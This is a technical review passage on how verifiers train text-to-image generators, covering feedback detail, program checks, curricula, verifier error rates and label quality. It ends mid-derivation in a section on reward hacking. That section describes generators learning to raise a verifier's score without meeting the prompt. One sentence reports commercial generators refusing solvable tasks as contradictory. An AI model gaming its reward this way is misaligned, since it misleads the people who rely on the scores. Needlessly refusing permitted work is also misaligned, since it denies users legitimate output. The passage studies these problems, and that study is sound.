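SuperIntelliAgent gained 11 and 7 points on GenEval, but the test did not isolate the effect of any one of the system's many parts. Several other studies change one feature of the feedback or the prompts and keep most of the rest the same. In all of them, the generator trains once, on prompts chosen in advance, and then stays fixed for testing. Their results help explain what kind of feedback teaches a generator to combine objects correctly, but they are not evidence about how long the benefit lasts as updates continue.

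### Detail of the feedback

*OmniVerifier-C1* compares binary verdicts with graded scores by training the same generators on each. Every run took 200 steps of DiffusionNFT on 16 A800 graphics processors. The prompts came from ShareGPT-4o-Image, a collection that had also supplied prompts for training the verifier. The paper tests a third reward as well, from UnifiedReward, a separate learned model that gives each image a continuous score without listing conditions. The GenEval scores were:

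| Generator | Before training | Binary verdict | UnifiedReward | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.74 | 0.76 | Not tested | 0.82 |

Binary verdicts raised the GenEval scores of all three generators by only 0.02, a quarter or less of the gain from graded scores. With GenEval's usual four images per prompt, the margin of error for a difference between two generators is about 0.024, so none of these gains is convincing alone. The effect is probably real, though, because all three generators improved by the same amount. Its small size fits the earlier calculation that a binary verdict leaves most pairs of imperfect images tied.

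UnifiedReward produced more than half of the graded verifier's gain without checking conditions one by one. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having scores between pass and fail, and less from checking each condition separately. But UnifiedReward is a different model with different training, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The graded verifier is also slightly better than the binary one, scoring 0.684 on ViVerBench, a test of verifiers, against at most 0.672. A cleaner experiment would have kept the graded verifier and converted its scores to pass or fail.

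The paper also used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no part in preparing the data, to score images for 500 held-out prompts every ten steps. Its ratings also showed larger and steadier improvement with graded scores. Gemini followed the same procedure of splitting each prompt into conditions, so it independently checks the answers but not the definition of a good image.

*Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of itemised questions. Its system, CompGen, first builds a scene graph, which is a diagram of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. A language model then writes the prompt from the graph, so the conditions don't have to be extracted from the text. The vision-language model LLaVA-v1.6-13B answers a yes-or-no question about each condition, and its average probability of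 "yes" is the reward for GRPO. In a comparison run, the same model answered one question about whether the image matched the whole prompt.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.1 | 62.2 | 54.9 |
| One question per image | 44.0 | 73.4 | 61.4 |
| One question per condition | 53.9 | 78.7 | 66.6 |

The separate questions mattered most on GenEval, perhaps because it gives no credit to an image with any mistake. A reward based on these questions raised the GenEval score by 11.8 points, while a single overall judgement raised it by only 1.9. The questions may not account for the whole difference, because the full system also controls the difficulty of its prompts and the paper does not specify whether the single-question run did the same.

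How much itemised feedback helps also depends on the quality of the answers. When InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model, answered CompGen's questions, the average rose only to 57.2 and the GenEval score did not change.

A list of items can also omit the conditions that matter. *Multigranular Alignment via Linguistic Decomposition and Reward Optimization* (Liu, Jin and Chiang, 2026) describes GranAligner, in which a tagging model lists the objects it recognises in an image and a language model rates how well each fits the prompt. For "a white sheep and a red car", a picture of a sheep alone gets a good rating for the sheep, and nothing on the list records that the car is missing. A second score compares a caption of the image with the prompt and might reflect the omission, but only indirectly.

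Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with these rewards raised the CLIP similarity between image and text from 0.3176 to 0.3214. GranAligner's other component, which encodes each noun phrase separately during generation and needs no such fine-tuning, raised it to 0.3346. The rewards therefore contributed little by themselves, although CLIP similarity is a poor measure of missing objects.

### A correct image to compare with

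A verifier must work out the right route through a maze before it can judge a drawn one, and it may make a mistake at either step. *OmniVerifier-C1* expresses the total error as $\epsilon_{\text{reasoning}}+\epsilon_{\text{judge}}$. If the verifier also receives an image of the solution, it can compare the two images, and only $\epsilon_{\text{judge}}$ remains.

The paper tests this on six kinds of visual puzzle. The generator, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, receives a picture of the puzzle and has to draw the solution. It first trained on solved examples, then went through reinforcement learning with a verifier that either had the correct image or did not:

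| Puzzle | Before training | Solved examples | Verifier without reference | Verifier with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 17.3 | 56.8 | 67.8 | 85.3 |
| Larger maze | 8.7 | 19.0 | 34.8 | 51.9 |
| Sudoku, four by four | 22.2 | 63.6 | 77.7 | 90.0 |
| Sudoku with more blanks | 5.6 | 30.0 | 50.7 | 63.0 |

The reference raised scores by 17.5 points on mazes and 12.2 on Sudoku. The gains were about as large on bigger mazes and harder Sudoku grids, neither of which appeared in training. Scores rose by 9 to 17 points on the other four puzzles, such as predicting the next figure in a sequence. The reference added only about three points on two broader tests of image editing that requires reasoning.

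Most prompts have no single correct image, so they allow no such reference. Three black keys, four chickens and a fabric blanket could appear in many arrangements, and a verifier that compared each picture with one reference arrangement might penalise a correct image for putting the chickens on the other side. To avoid this, the verifier would have to identify which differences matter, which requires the understanding of the prompt that the reference was meant to replace. The paper limits its claim to puzzles with one solution and leaves open-ended prompts to future work.

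Anyone who has the correct images can also train on them directly. On ordinary mazes, the solved examples account for 39.5 points of the 68-point gain. This agrees with the chart experiment in the previous section, where reliable training images mattered more than up-to-date feedback.

### Exact checking by code

Program verifiers need no reference image because they accept any picture that obeys a set of rules. Li and colleagues' system, Verifiable Visual Rewards (September 2026), works this way. It handles only flat coloured shapes, but it can check 46 types of condition on their colour, number, position, size and contact.

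Free combination of conditions can produce impossible prompts. If A must contain B, B must contain C and C must contain A, each pair of conditions is possible but all three together are not. The system avoids this by starting with a picture:

1. A program places shapes on a canvas.
2. It lists statements that are true of this scene, such as "there are more red circles than blue squares".
3. It selects some of these statements as conditions and turns them into a prompt with fixed templates.
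4. The verifier must accept the original picture, and must reject it once the program has changed one of the conditions.

The code also estimates the background from the image's border and removes small specks before it looks for objects. A separate function then tests each condition.

On the system's own benchmark, VVRBench, an image succeeds only if every condition passes. During training, it can earn partial credit. The reward is a weighted average of the scores for objects, relations, background and unwanted extras, multiplied by penalties. Take "three red circles to the left of two blue squares". If one square is missing and everything else is right, the average is 0.94 and the count penalty lowers the reward to 0.73. If all the shapes are right but the circles are on the wrong side, the average is 0.85 and the relation penalty lowers the reward to 0.21. A generator therefore can't get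 most of the reward by learning to count and ignoring positions.

The code can still disagree with people. In an audit of single conditions, it matched 454 of 508 human labels, or 89.4 per cent. Li and colleagues then used those labels to adjust the rules. The released version matches 94.7 per cent of the same labels, so its agreement with people may be lower on new images.

For training, they used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Flow-GRPO, with 3,000 updates of 768 images each. They estimate the difficulty of a task by adding up its conditions. A condition on the colour, shape or number of $n$ objects adds $1+\log_2 n$, and so does a typical relation among $n$ objects. The prompt about circles and squares comes to 17.1. The easy training set contains tasks of up to 20 with at most one relation or layout condition each, while the matched set follows the benchmark's own range of 3 to 48. The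 percentages of benchmark tasks solved were:

| Complexity | Before training | Easy tasks | Matched tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–16 | 12.0 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| 16–21 | 1.2 | 45.5 | 59.2 |
| 21–26 | 0.4 | 17.5 | 45.6 |
| 26–31 | 0.1 | 8.4 | 38.4 |
| 31–48 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 21.8 |
| All | 2.8 | 28.3 | 46.6 |

Training on easy tasks improved results on harder ones, but the benefit shrank as scenes became more crowded. In the hardest range, the generator trained on easy tasks had an average partial score of 0.87 for counts, but it got every count right in only 15 per cent of images. After training on matched tasks, the figures were 0.97 and 48 per cent. Small errors add up when a prompt has many conditions, so a generator can handle each kind of condition fairly well and still fail most complex prompts. Generators seem to need training on complex scenes to meet all the conditions at once.

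After training, this small generator solved 46.6 per cent, well above the 19.2 per cent solved by FLUX.2-dev, the best open-weight generator that Li and colleagues tested without this training. GPT-Image-2, a commercial generator, solved 86.9 per cent, so reinforcement learning on coloured shapes still leaves the small generator far behind the strongest systems, even on shapes.

The skills also transferred to ordinary prompts. The generator trained on easy tasks improved from 0.616 to 0.729 on GenEval, although its training tasks contained only geometric shapes. On 160 natural prompts from four benchmarks, people preferred its images to the original generator's, with a win rate of 71.6 per cent (95 per cent interval 66 to 77). Its score for writing legible text in images rose from 0.476 to 0.587, which is harder to explain because the training tasks contain no text to draw. The training may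 have made the generator follow prompts more closely in general, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Transfer was much weaker on GenEval2, a newer benchmark judged by a vision-language model. The score rose only from 0.237 to 0.268, and with 80 test prompts, a change that small could be due to chance. Training on the matched tasks raised the score to 0.360, while training on GenEval2's own kind of prompt raised it to 0.454. On this benchmark, at least, training on complex scenes transferred better than training on simple ones.

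The trained generator also drew some objects flat, including a vase that appeared as a plain shape without shading, and its scores on two automatic measures of beauty and human preference fell slightly. Mixing the easy shape tasks with an equal number of GenEval2 prompts restored the shading. The generator trained on this mixture scored 0.718 on GenEval and 0.478 on GenEval2, and people preferred its images to those from training on GenEval2 prompts alone, with a win rate of 58.6 per cent. Exact checks on artificial scenes therefore seem most useful as a supplement to training on natural prompts, though Li and colleagues have tried this on only one generator with one update rule.

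### Difficulty and order of the prompts

CompGen's results conflict with the finding that easy tasks are enough to bring some improvement. The system, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, rates a scene graph with $O$ objects, $A$ attributes and $R$ relations as:

$$\mathrm{Diff}=O\cdot\max\!\left(1,\frac{A}{O}\right)\cdot\max\!\left(1,\frac{R}{O}\right)$$

A scene of a white rabbit eating a fresh carrot under a tree heavy with apples has four objects, two attributes and three relations, so its difficulty is 4. With eight attributes and eight relations, it would be 16. To find graphs of a chosen difficulty, the system adds and deletes elements at random. It accepts every change that moves the graph towards the target range, and sometimes accepts one that moves it away, so that the search doesn't get stuck on a few similar structures.

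Wang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 10,000 prompts from different parts of this scale:

| Training prompts | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 62.2 | 54.9 |
| Levels 1 to 3 | 30.2 | 40.2 | 40.9 |
| Levels 8 to 10 | 24.8 | 50.9 | 42.4 |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 53.9 | 78.7 | 66.6 |

Training on only easy or only hard prompts left the generator worse than no training. The average fell more than 12 points below its starting value, which a lack of practice on the missing levels can't explain, so these runs must have damaged abilities the generator already had. The paper suggests catastrophic forgetting as the cause for the hard prompts, but reports no test that would confirm it. Li and colleagues' easy tasks could have given a different result because of the generator, the learned verifier or the meaning of "easy", since levels 1 to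 3 allow at most three objects and the shape tasks often have more. Training on a narrow set of prompts is evidently risky in some set-ups, but these two studies don't establish which.

Prompt order had a smaller effect. Wang and colleagues compared a random order, a strict progression from easy to hard, and a gradual one. In the gradual schedule, the centre of the sampling distribution, $x_t$, moves from the easiest level to the hardest. The probability of drawing a prompt from level $j$ is proportional to $\exp\!\big(-(x_t-\mu_j)^2/2\sigma^2\big)$, where $\mu_j$ is the level's position on the scale and $\sigma$ controls how far sampling spreads to neighbouring levels.

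The GenEval score rose from 42.1 to 52.1 with the random order, 53.8 with the strict progression and 54.6 with the gradual one. The structured orders thus added 1.7 to 2.5 points to the 10-point gain from the random order. Each score is the peak of a single run, and the differences are about as large as GenEval's margin of error, so the benefit of a curriculum is plausible but unproven. Performance under the structured schedules eventually declined with further training, so the stopping point also matters.

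As published, the schedule can affect training only through which prompts the generator is trained on and when. The paper also describes it as a weighting of the rewards, but in the formula the weights for all difficulty levels add up to 1 and multiply the same reward, so they leave it unchanged.

A similar doubt applies to the paper's comparison of difficulty measures. Training with the formula above gave an average score 4.6 points higher than training with a simple sum of objects, attributes and relations. But with a limit of ten, the sum allows a prompt only ten elements in total, while the formula allows ten objects, ten attributes and ten relations. The advantage may come from training on more complex prompts rather than from ranking prompts better by difficulty.

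A suitable prompt is still of little use if all the images generated from it are alike, since the verifier then has nothing to compare. In *HiCoGen*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary sampling produces too little variety for reinforcement learning. They analyse a simplified model of generation in which the total added randomness is fixed, $\int\eta(t)^2\,dt=C$. Later steps pull images back towards familiar patterns and cancel part of any earlier disturbance, but they cancel more of a disturbance that arrives late. Randomness therefore varies the final images most when it is added early, while the layout is still forming. Adding all of it at the start would maximise their objective, so the smooth decline they use in practice is a compromise.

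### Skills that gain most and least

*OmniVerifier-C1* reports separate GenEval scores for each skill and for all three generators. The table averages the gains from graded feedback. It also gives the net reduction in failures, because some skills had much more room to improve:

| Skill | Average gain in points | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 17 | 23% |
| Attribute binding | 16 | 33% |
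| Counting | 11 | 37% |
| Two objects | 9 | 55% |
| Colours | 7 | 43% |

Scores for single objects barely changed because the generators already drew 99 per cent of them correctly. Position gained the most points but improved least when measured by the failures that remain. It was still the weakest skill after training, with scores of 0.41 to 0.51.

Flow-GRPO, with GenEval's own detector and rules as the verifier, brought Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium close to a perfect position score, so position is not inherently hard to teach. The gains here may be smaller because a learned verifier's answers about position are less precise, or because fewer training prompts specify it. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained one generator on easy shape tasks, with a verifier that measures positions and counts directly from pixels, and another on GenEval2 prompts. The first scored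 0.150 higher on position, 0.103 higher on counting and 0.025 higher on attribute binding, with little difference elsewhere.

SuperIntelliAgent showed a different pattern, with clear gains only on counting and two-object prompts. So skills don't improve in a fixed order. What a generator learns depends on where it started, which conditions the prompts contain and how reliably the verifier checks them.

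Conditions that involve whole groups of objects are difficult even for strong commercial generators. On Li and colleagues' hardest tasks, seven such generators satisfied 98 per cent of colour conditions on average but only 31 per cent of those requiring equal numbers of two kinds of object. GenEval has no category for comparing quantities, so a high score on it does not show that a generator can satisfy such conditions.

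### Gains under a judge not used in training

Improvements usually survive a change of judge, but they tend to be smaller. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium allows a rough comparison because several studies trained it and tested it on GenEval:

| Source of the reward | GenEval before | GenEval after |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval's own detector and rules (Flow-GRPO) | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Graded learned verifier (*OmniVerifier-C1*) | 0.66 | 0.77 |
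| Program verifier, easy shape tasks (Li and colleagues) | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The gain was almost three times as large when the same judge was used for training and testing. The first run also trained on prompts like GenEval's and lasted much longer than the second, so sharing a judge explains only part of the difference. Gains of 0.11 from two very different verifiers are still good evidence that the generator learned something about composition that a third judge can detect.

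CompGen's gains also held up under GenEval's detector, which its rewards did not use. The method added 10.2 points to SimpleAR, a small autoregressive generator, in addition to the 11.8 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5. GranAligner had a smaller gain under GLIP, a detector that its training did not use. GLIP found both requested objects in 35.4 per cent of GranAligner's images, compared with 31.0 per cent for the original generator and 34.9 per cent for the best competing method.

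The model that scores a benchmark isn't always independent of the training verifier, even when the two have different names. In CompGen's comparison of verifiers, InstructBLIP gave the lowest average and no gain on GenEval, yet it produced the highest score on T2I-CompBench's complex prompts, 39.2 per cent against 37.7 for the much better LLaVA verifier. That part of T2I-CompBench relies partly on BLIP, an earlier model from the same family as InstructBLIP. The generator may have learned to satisfy judgements the two models share, including mistaken ones.

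Human judgement would be the most convincing check on the gains described here, but only those of Li and colleagues' generators have been checked this way. Their annotators chose between whole images, so the 71.6 per cent win rate reflects both faithfulness and appearance and does not measure how many more conditions the preferred images satisfied.

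## How often is the verifier wrong, and what do its errors do to the training data?

After training, the verifier in *OmniVerifier-C1* agreed with people on 94 per cent of single questions, but it scored only 0.684 on ViVerBench, a benchmark for verifiers where guessing scores 0.5. The gap is largely because ViVerBench has harder questions, as experts deliberately made many of its mistakes hard to spot. The 94 per cent figure comes from 200 held-out questions about generated images, with a 95 per cent interval of about 90 to 97 per cent. Three of the paper's authors and two doctoral students labelled 40 questions each, so only one person judged each question.

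### Accuracy by skill

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner*, built ViVerBench from 3,594 items in 16 tasks, half of them true and half false. The verifier answers true or false and has to explain every "false". For objects, attributes and counting, experts took an image that matched its prompt and changed a detail of one or the other. Scripts generated the items on positions and mazes. The table gives the share of correct true-or-false answers:

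| Task | *OmniVerifier-C1* | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes drawn around objects | 0.859 | 0.831 | 0.875 | 0.961 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.766 | 0.746 | 0.761 | 0.955 |
| Objects | 0.758 | 0.696 | 0.763 | 0.938 |
| Positions | 0.736 | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.988 |
| Attributes | 0.735 | 0.737 | 0.750 | 0.940 |
| Counting | 0.559 | 0.659 | 0.698 | 0.918 |
| Mazes | 0.466 | 0.507 | 0.580 | 0.997 |
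| All 16 tasks | 0.684 | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.932 |

Mazes matter little for ordinary prompts, but counting is one of the main skills a generator has to learn from the verifier's feedback. The original counting scores are all consistent with a test of 182 questions, few enough that guessing could easily produce a score of 0.559. OmniVerifier-M1, which Zhang and colleagues trained to draw boxes around errors, did about as well, scoring 0.565 on counting and 0.680 overall.

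A verifier can also give a wrong explanation for a correct verdict. In a stricter version of the test, a correct "false" counted only if another model, GPT-4.1, judged the explanation consistent with the real fault. GPT-5's counting score fell from 0.659 to 0.505, so nearly a quarter of its correct counting answers failed this check. In a system that redraws images from critiques, such a verifier would correctly reject the image, but its critique would lead to the wrong change.

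Earlier tests had raised doubts about learned judges. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon et al., 2024) found that question-based methods such as TIFA and Davidsonian Scene Graph did not significantly outperform the simpler CLIP similarity score, particularly on a hard set of naturally occurring generator errors. Li and colleagues cite *MJ-Bench*, which tests multimodal reward models as judges of generated images, as evidence that learned evaluators make mistakes on judgements that matter for following instructions. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (December 2025) extends such tests to reward models for interleaved text and images.

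The GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores date from October 2025, and newer models have replaced both. *CDH-Bench* (2026) tests whether more recent models answer from what an image shows or from what common sense suggests. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly on the images labelled CF (evidently for "counterfactual") and 88 per cent on those labelled CS ("commonsense"). GPT-5.4 scored 64 and 93 per cent. These questions differ from ViVerBench's, so the higher scores do not measure progress on it. The gap between the two models on CF images is still relevant, because generators often draw things that contradict common sense, such as a dog with five legs, and a verifier that relies on expectation would accept them.

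### How GenEval's detector diverged from human judgement

A judge can also become less accurate without changing at all. When GenEval appeared in 2023, its detector and rules agreed with people on 83 per cent of images. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, repeated the comparison with eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. Three people judged each image, for 23,226 annotations in total, and all three agreed on 85 per cent of the images. The table shows five of the generators:

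| Generator | GenEval's score | People's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

GenEval ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash Image below Qwen-Image, while people rank it slightly above. GenEval's detector was trained on the photographs in MS COCO, where a dining table usually appears from above, with chairs or people around it. When the generator BAGEL drew a table that looked different, the detector missed it. GenEval's rules also cause errors, since they are likely to reject a correct image of a suitcase under a table because the two objects overlap. When a language model added detail to the prompts beforehand, people scored all four of the newest generators at 94.8 per cent or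 higher, which leaves GenEval little room to measure further progress.

The differences in the table understate the number of mistakes, because wrong rejections and wrong acceptances partly cancel out. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, wrong rejections exceeded wrong acceptances by 17.7 points, and 93.1 per cent of the images were correct. GenEval must therefore have rejected at least 19 per cent of the correct images. *EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for controlling generation, reports that GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 of the method's images that GenEval had rejected and judged 190 of them correct. The audit covered only rejected images, so it cannot show how many incorrect images GenEval accepted.

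GenEval 2 has 800 prompts with 3 to 10 conditions each, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". Its scoring method, Soft-TIFA, writes one question per condition from the template that produced the prompt. The VLM Qwen3-VL gives the probability of the correct answer to each question, and the geometric mean of these probabilities estimates whether the whole image is right. Kamath and colleagues found that a correct image scores higher than a wrong one 94.5 per cent of the time with Soft-TIFA, compared with 92.4 per cent with a single question about the whole prompt and 91.6 per cent with TIFA.

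Soft-TIFA ranks images well, but its absolute scores are too generous. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6 per cent for whole prompts, while people gave the model 31.0. Unlike the human score, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean gives partial credit to an image with a fault.

A VLM used in place of the detector can still become less accurate as new generators appear. Kamath and colleagues compared three Qwen models released between August 2024 and September 2025. When asked a single question about the whole prompt, each model judged images from older generators well but was less accurate on images from generators released after the model. Asking a separate question about each condition reduced this decline. SuperIntelliAgent keeps its verifier fixed while the generator changes, so the verifier may be less accurate at the end of a run than at the start.

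### From error rates to label quality

What matters for training is how many of the accepted images are truly correct. Let $p$ be the share of the generator's images that are correct, $a$ the share of correct images that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong images that it accepts. Then:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose the verifier accepts 90 per cent of correct images and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If the generator succeeds one time in five, then out of 1,000 images the verifier accepts 180 of the 200 correct ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so 69 per cent of the accepted images are correct. If the generator succeeds one time in twenty, the verifier accepts 45 of the 50 correct images and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, and only 32 per cent of the accepted images are correct.

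Li and colleagues' shape tasks provide real success rates for the generator FLUX.2-dev. Applying the same two error rates to them gives:

| Complexity of the task | Images that are correct | Accepted images that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3–16 | 49.9% | 90% |
| 16–21 | 24.3% | 74% |
| 21–26 | 12.4% | 56% |
| 26–31 | 5.9% | 36% |
| 31–48 | 2.2% | 17% |

The labels are therefore worst on the hardest prompts, where the generator has the most to learn. By the same formula, the odds that an accepted image is correct equal the generator's odds of success multiplied by $a/f$. For 90 per cent of accepted images to be correct when the generator succeeds one time in twenty, $a/f$ would have to be 171. A verifier that accepts 90 per cent of correct images could then accept only about one in every 190 wrong images.

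Are error rates of 10 per cent realistic? The next table converts some measured accuracies into the same terms:

| Verifier | Correct images accepted | Wrong images accepted | Accepted images correct, success one in five | Accepted images correct, success one in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 10% | 69% | 32% |
| As accurate as Soft-TIFA on GenEval 2 | 87% | 13% | 63% | 26% |
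| As accurate as *OmniVerifier-C1* on ViVerBench | 68% | 32% | 35% | 10% |
| Seven separate checks, each 94% accurate | 65% | 4% | 80% | 45% |

The second row assumes that the scores of correct and wrong images follow two bell curves of equal width, with a threshold that makes both error rates equal. This row may be optimistic because the 94.5 per cent comes from comparing images from different prompts, and long prompts tend to produce both more failures and lower scores. Telling correct from wrong images for the same prompt, as training requires, could be harder. The third row assumes equal accuracy on true and false items, and is probably pessimistic because ViVerBench's mistakes are unusually subtle.

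The last row assumes that every condition must pass, that errors are independent and that each wrong image has exactly one fault. $a/f$ is then $0.94/0.06$, or about 16, however many conditions the prompt has. More data is still lost with longer prompts, because the verifier would accept only 42 per cent of the perfect images with 14 conditions instead of seven.

Wrong labels have a different effect when the training data consists of preference pairs. Suppose the verifier accepts 90 per cent of correct images and 10 per cent of wrong ones, and one generated image in twenty is correct. If each pair combines an accepted image with a rejected one, 67 per cent of pairs would contain two wrong images, and only 0.4 per cent would have a wrong winner and a correct loser. A pair of two wrong images can still be useful if the winner has fewer faults. If the winner was accepted only because the verifier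 missed its fault, the generator learns nothing from the pair about the condition in question, or learns the fault.

When the generator is strong, most of the rejected images can be correct. If it succeeds 19 times in 20, then out of 1,000 images the same verifier rejects 95 of the 950 correct ones and 45 of the 50 wrong ones, so 68 per cent of the rejected images are correct. Most rejections in the *EPIC* audit were also mistaken. DPO would use these correct images as the losers in its preference pairs and train the generator away from them.

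### Errors that repeat across attempts

When a system retries until the verifier accepts an image, each attempt is another chance to accept a wrong one. For example, a system might make up to five attempts at each of 100 hard prompts, with 5 per cent of its images correct. If the verifier misjudges 10 per cent of both correct and wrong images, and its errors are independent, about 17 prompts end with a correct image accepted, 36 with a wrong image accepted, and 47 with no image accepted.

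Now suppose the errors depend on the prompt, so that the verifier accepts every wrong image for 10 of the prompts and none for the other 90. Its average error rate is unchanged, but only about 10 prompts end with a wrong image, while 19 end with a correct one. Errors that repeat on the same prompts therefore put fewer false labels into the data, because extra attempts at the other 90 prompts cannot produce any.

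These false labels resemble one another, so they do not cancel out over many updates. For example, a verifier might always accept dark brown keys as black but detect other faults. It would then reject images until the generator produced either a correct one or one whose only fault was brown keys. If it accepted the image with brown keys, that image would become the winner of a preference pair, and the same could happen for other prompts that mention black objects. Training can reinforce such an error, since the generator makes more of the images that the verifier wrongly accepts.

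### Errors made before the verifier sees the image

Some errors arise when the verifier turns the prompt into questions, and they affect every image for that prompt. If the verifier omits the condition that the blanket is fabric, it cannot detect a plastic blanket, even if it answers the other six questions perfectly. If half the images that meet the other six conditions have a plastic blanket, half the accepted images will be wrong, and neither more attempts nor a better reading of the image would help. Kamath and colleagues note that questions written by a language model, as in TIFA, may not cover all of a complex prompt. Questions generated from templates avoid this problem, but only for prompts that also come from templates.

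A question can also be looser than the prompt. In one of *OmniVerifier-C1*'s worked examples, the prompt places a baboon on a patio, but the verifier's question is whether it is on "a patio or tiled surface", so an image of a baboon on a tiled bathroom floor would pass.

Ambiguous prompts have more than one reasonable list of conditions. "Three black keys" could mean door keys or piano keys, and a verifier that checks for only one reading rejects correct images of the other. The baboon prompt includes both a monochromatic view and dusk at "golden hour". The verifier failed the image for not being monochromatic, although a user might have cared more about the golden light. Other prompts barely describe anything visible, such as one that Kamath and colleagues cite from T2I-CompBench about the complex flavours of an aged wine. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues warn that words for atmosphere and style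 have no single correct answer and lead to excessive fault-finding.

The harm from an invented condition depends on how many images satisfy it. If the verifier adds the question "are the keys solid objects?" and every image passes, an image that met six of seven conditions now meets seven of eight. GRPO's advantages stay the same, because every score changes by the same linear rule. But a fixed threshold becomes easier to pass. Thirteen such questions would raise that image's score from 6/7 to 19/20, enough for a threshold of 0.95. If only some images satisfy the invented condition, such as the chickens standing on the blanket, the verifier rejects correct pictures and trains the generator to add something nobody requested.

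### What the remedies cost

Every way of removing false labels also discards correct images or costs money. The table compares several rules on 10,000 images from a generator that succeeds one time in twenty, so that 500 images are correct and 9,500 are wrong:

| Rule for accepting an image | Correct images kept | Wrong images kept | Accepted images that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 450 | 950 | 32% |
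| One verifier with a stricter threshold | 297 | 95 | 76% |
| Two verifiers must agree, independent errors | 405 | 95 | 81% |
| Two verifiers must agree, half of false acceptances shared | 405 | 475 | 46% |
| Majority of three verifiers, independent errors | 486 | 266 | 65% |

The stricter threshold lowers the share of wrong images accepted from 10 to 1 per cent, again assuming two bell curves of equal width, but it raises the share of correct images discarded from 10 to 41 per cent. The losses would probably be heaviest on long prompts, which is a serious drawback if generators need training on complex scenes, as Li and colleagues' results suggest.

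A second verifier removes more wrong images and loses fewer correct ones, provided that its mistakes differ from the first verifier's. If it accepts half the wrong images the first accepted, most of the benefit disappears. Two VLMs with similar training data may well share errors, and asking the same model twice would probably help even less. A detector paired with a VLM, or with Li and colleagues' pixel code where the scene allows it, is more likely to make independent errors. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) found that combining complementary verifiers gave stronger and more stable results when selecting images during generation. It did not train the generator on the selected images, so the benefit for training data remains an inference.

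Human audits can correct errors that all the verifiers share. At GenEval's original price of three dollars an image, checking all 1,400 images accepted by the single verifier would cost $4,200 and confirm 450 as correct, or about $9.30 per confirmed image. If the generator succeeded one time in five, that figure would fall to about $4.30. Checking a random sample of 200 accepted images would cost $600 and estimate the share of correct ones to within about 6 points, but it wouldn't correct the labels on the rest. Auditors would also have to check some rejected images to find correct ones, and read the list of conditions to see whether any are missing.

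Verifiers can also abstain by answering "unclear", and the system then leaves the image out. SuperIntelliAgent's rule of dropping pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.15 has a similar effect. Abstention works only if the verifier is unsure when it is likely to be wrong. *TRAPSBench* (2026), whose tests include scenes with hidden objects, reports that vision-language models encode the need for restraint but fail to express it in their answers. Models can also abstain when they should not. In Li and colleagues' tests, several commercial image generators occasionally declined shape tasks, calling them contradictory, although every task had a solution.

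Using a model to filter the verifier's own training data removes many examples with wrong labels, but also correctly labelled ones that are hard for that model. For *OmniVerifier-C1*, GPT-5 attempted each example ten times, and the team removed those on which its accuracy was below 60 per cent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used a similar filter with another model. If the filtering model is poor at counting, the new verifier receives fewer difficult counting examples and may inherit the weakness.

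## How do generators learn to satisfy the verifier without satisfying the prompt?

Reward hacking means raising the verifier's score without meeting the goal the score is meant to measure. For instance, a generator trained to draw six turtles might learn to draw something else that the verifier mistakes for six turtles. Every verifier makes some errors, but in reward hacking, training leads the generator to produce more of the images that the verifier wrongly scores highly.

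He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a stricter definition. They call a score $\hat R$ hackable if some generator $p^*$ that maximises it has lower true quality $R$, on average, than the original generator $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[R]<\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}[R]\quad\text{for some }p^*\in\arg\max_p\,\mathbb{E}_p[\hat R]$$

Suppose training raises the share of images that pass the verifier from 40 to 90 per cent, but raises the share that people accept only from 40 to 50 per cent. This is reward hacking in the broad sense, because most of the measured gain is not matched by a gain in what people accept. It does not meet the strict definition, which requires the generator to get worse, because the generator still improved.

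### Why training finds a verifier's blind spots

A verifier can judge almost all of the original generator's images correctly and still give a rare bad one a very high score. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best solution multiplies each image's original probability by $e^{\hat R/\beta}$, as in the derivation of DPO. He and colleagues compare two images by dividing one probability by the other:

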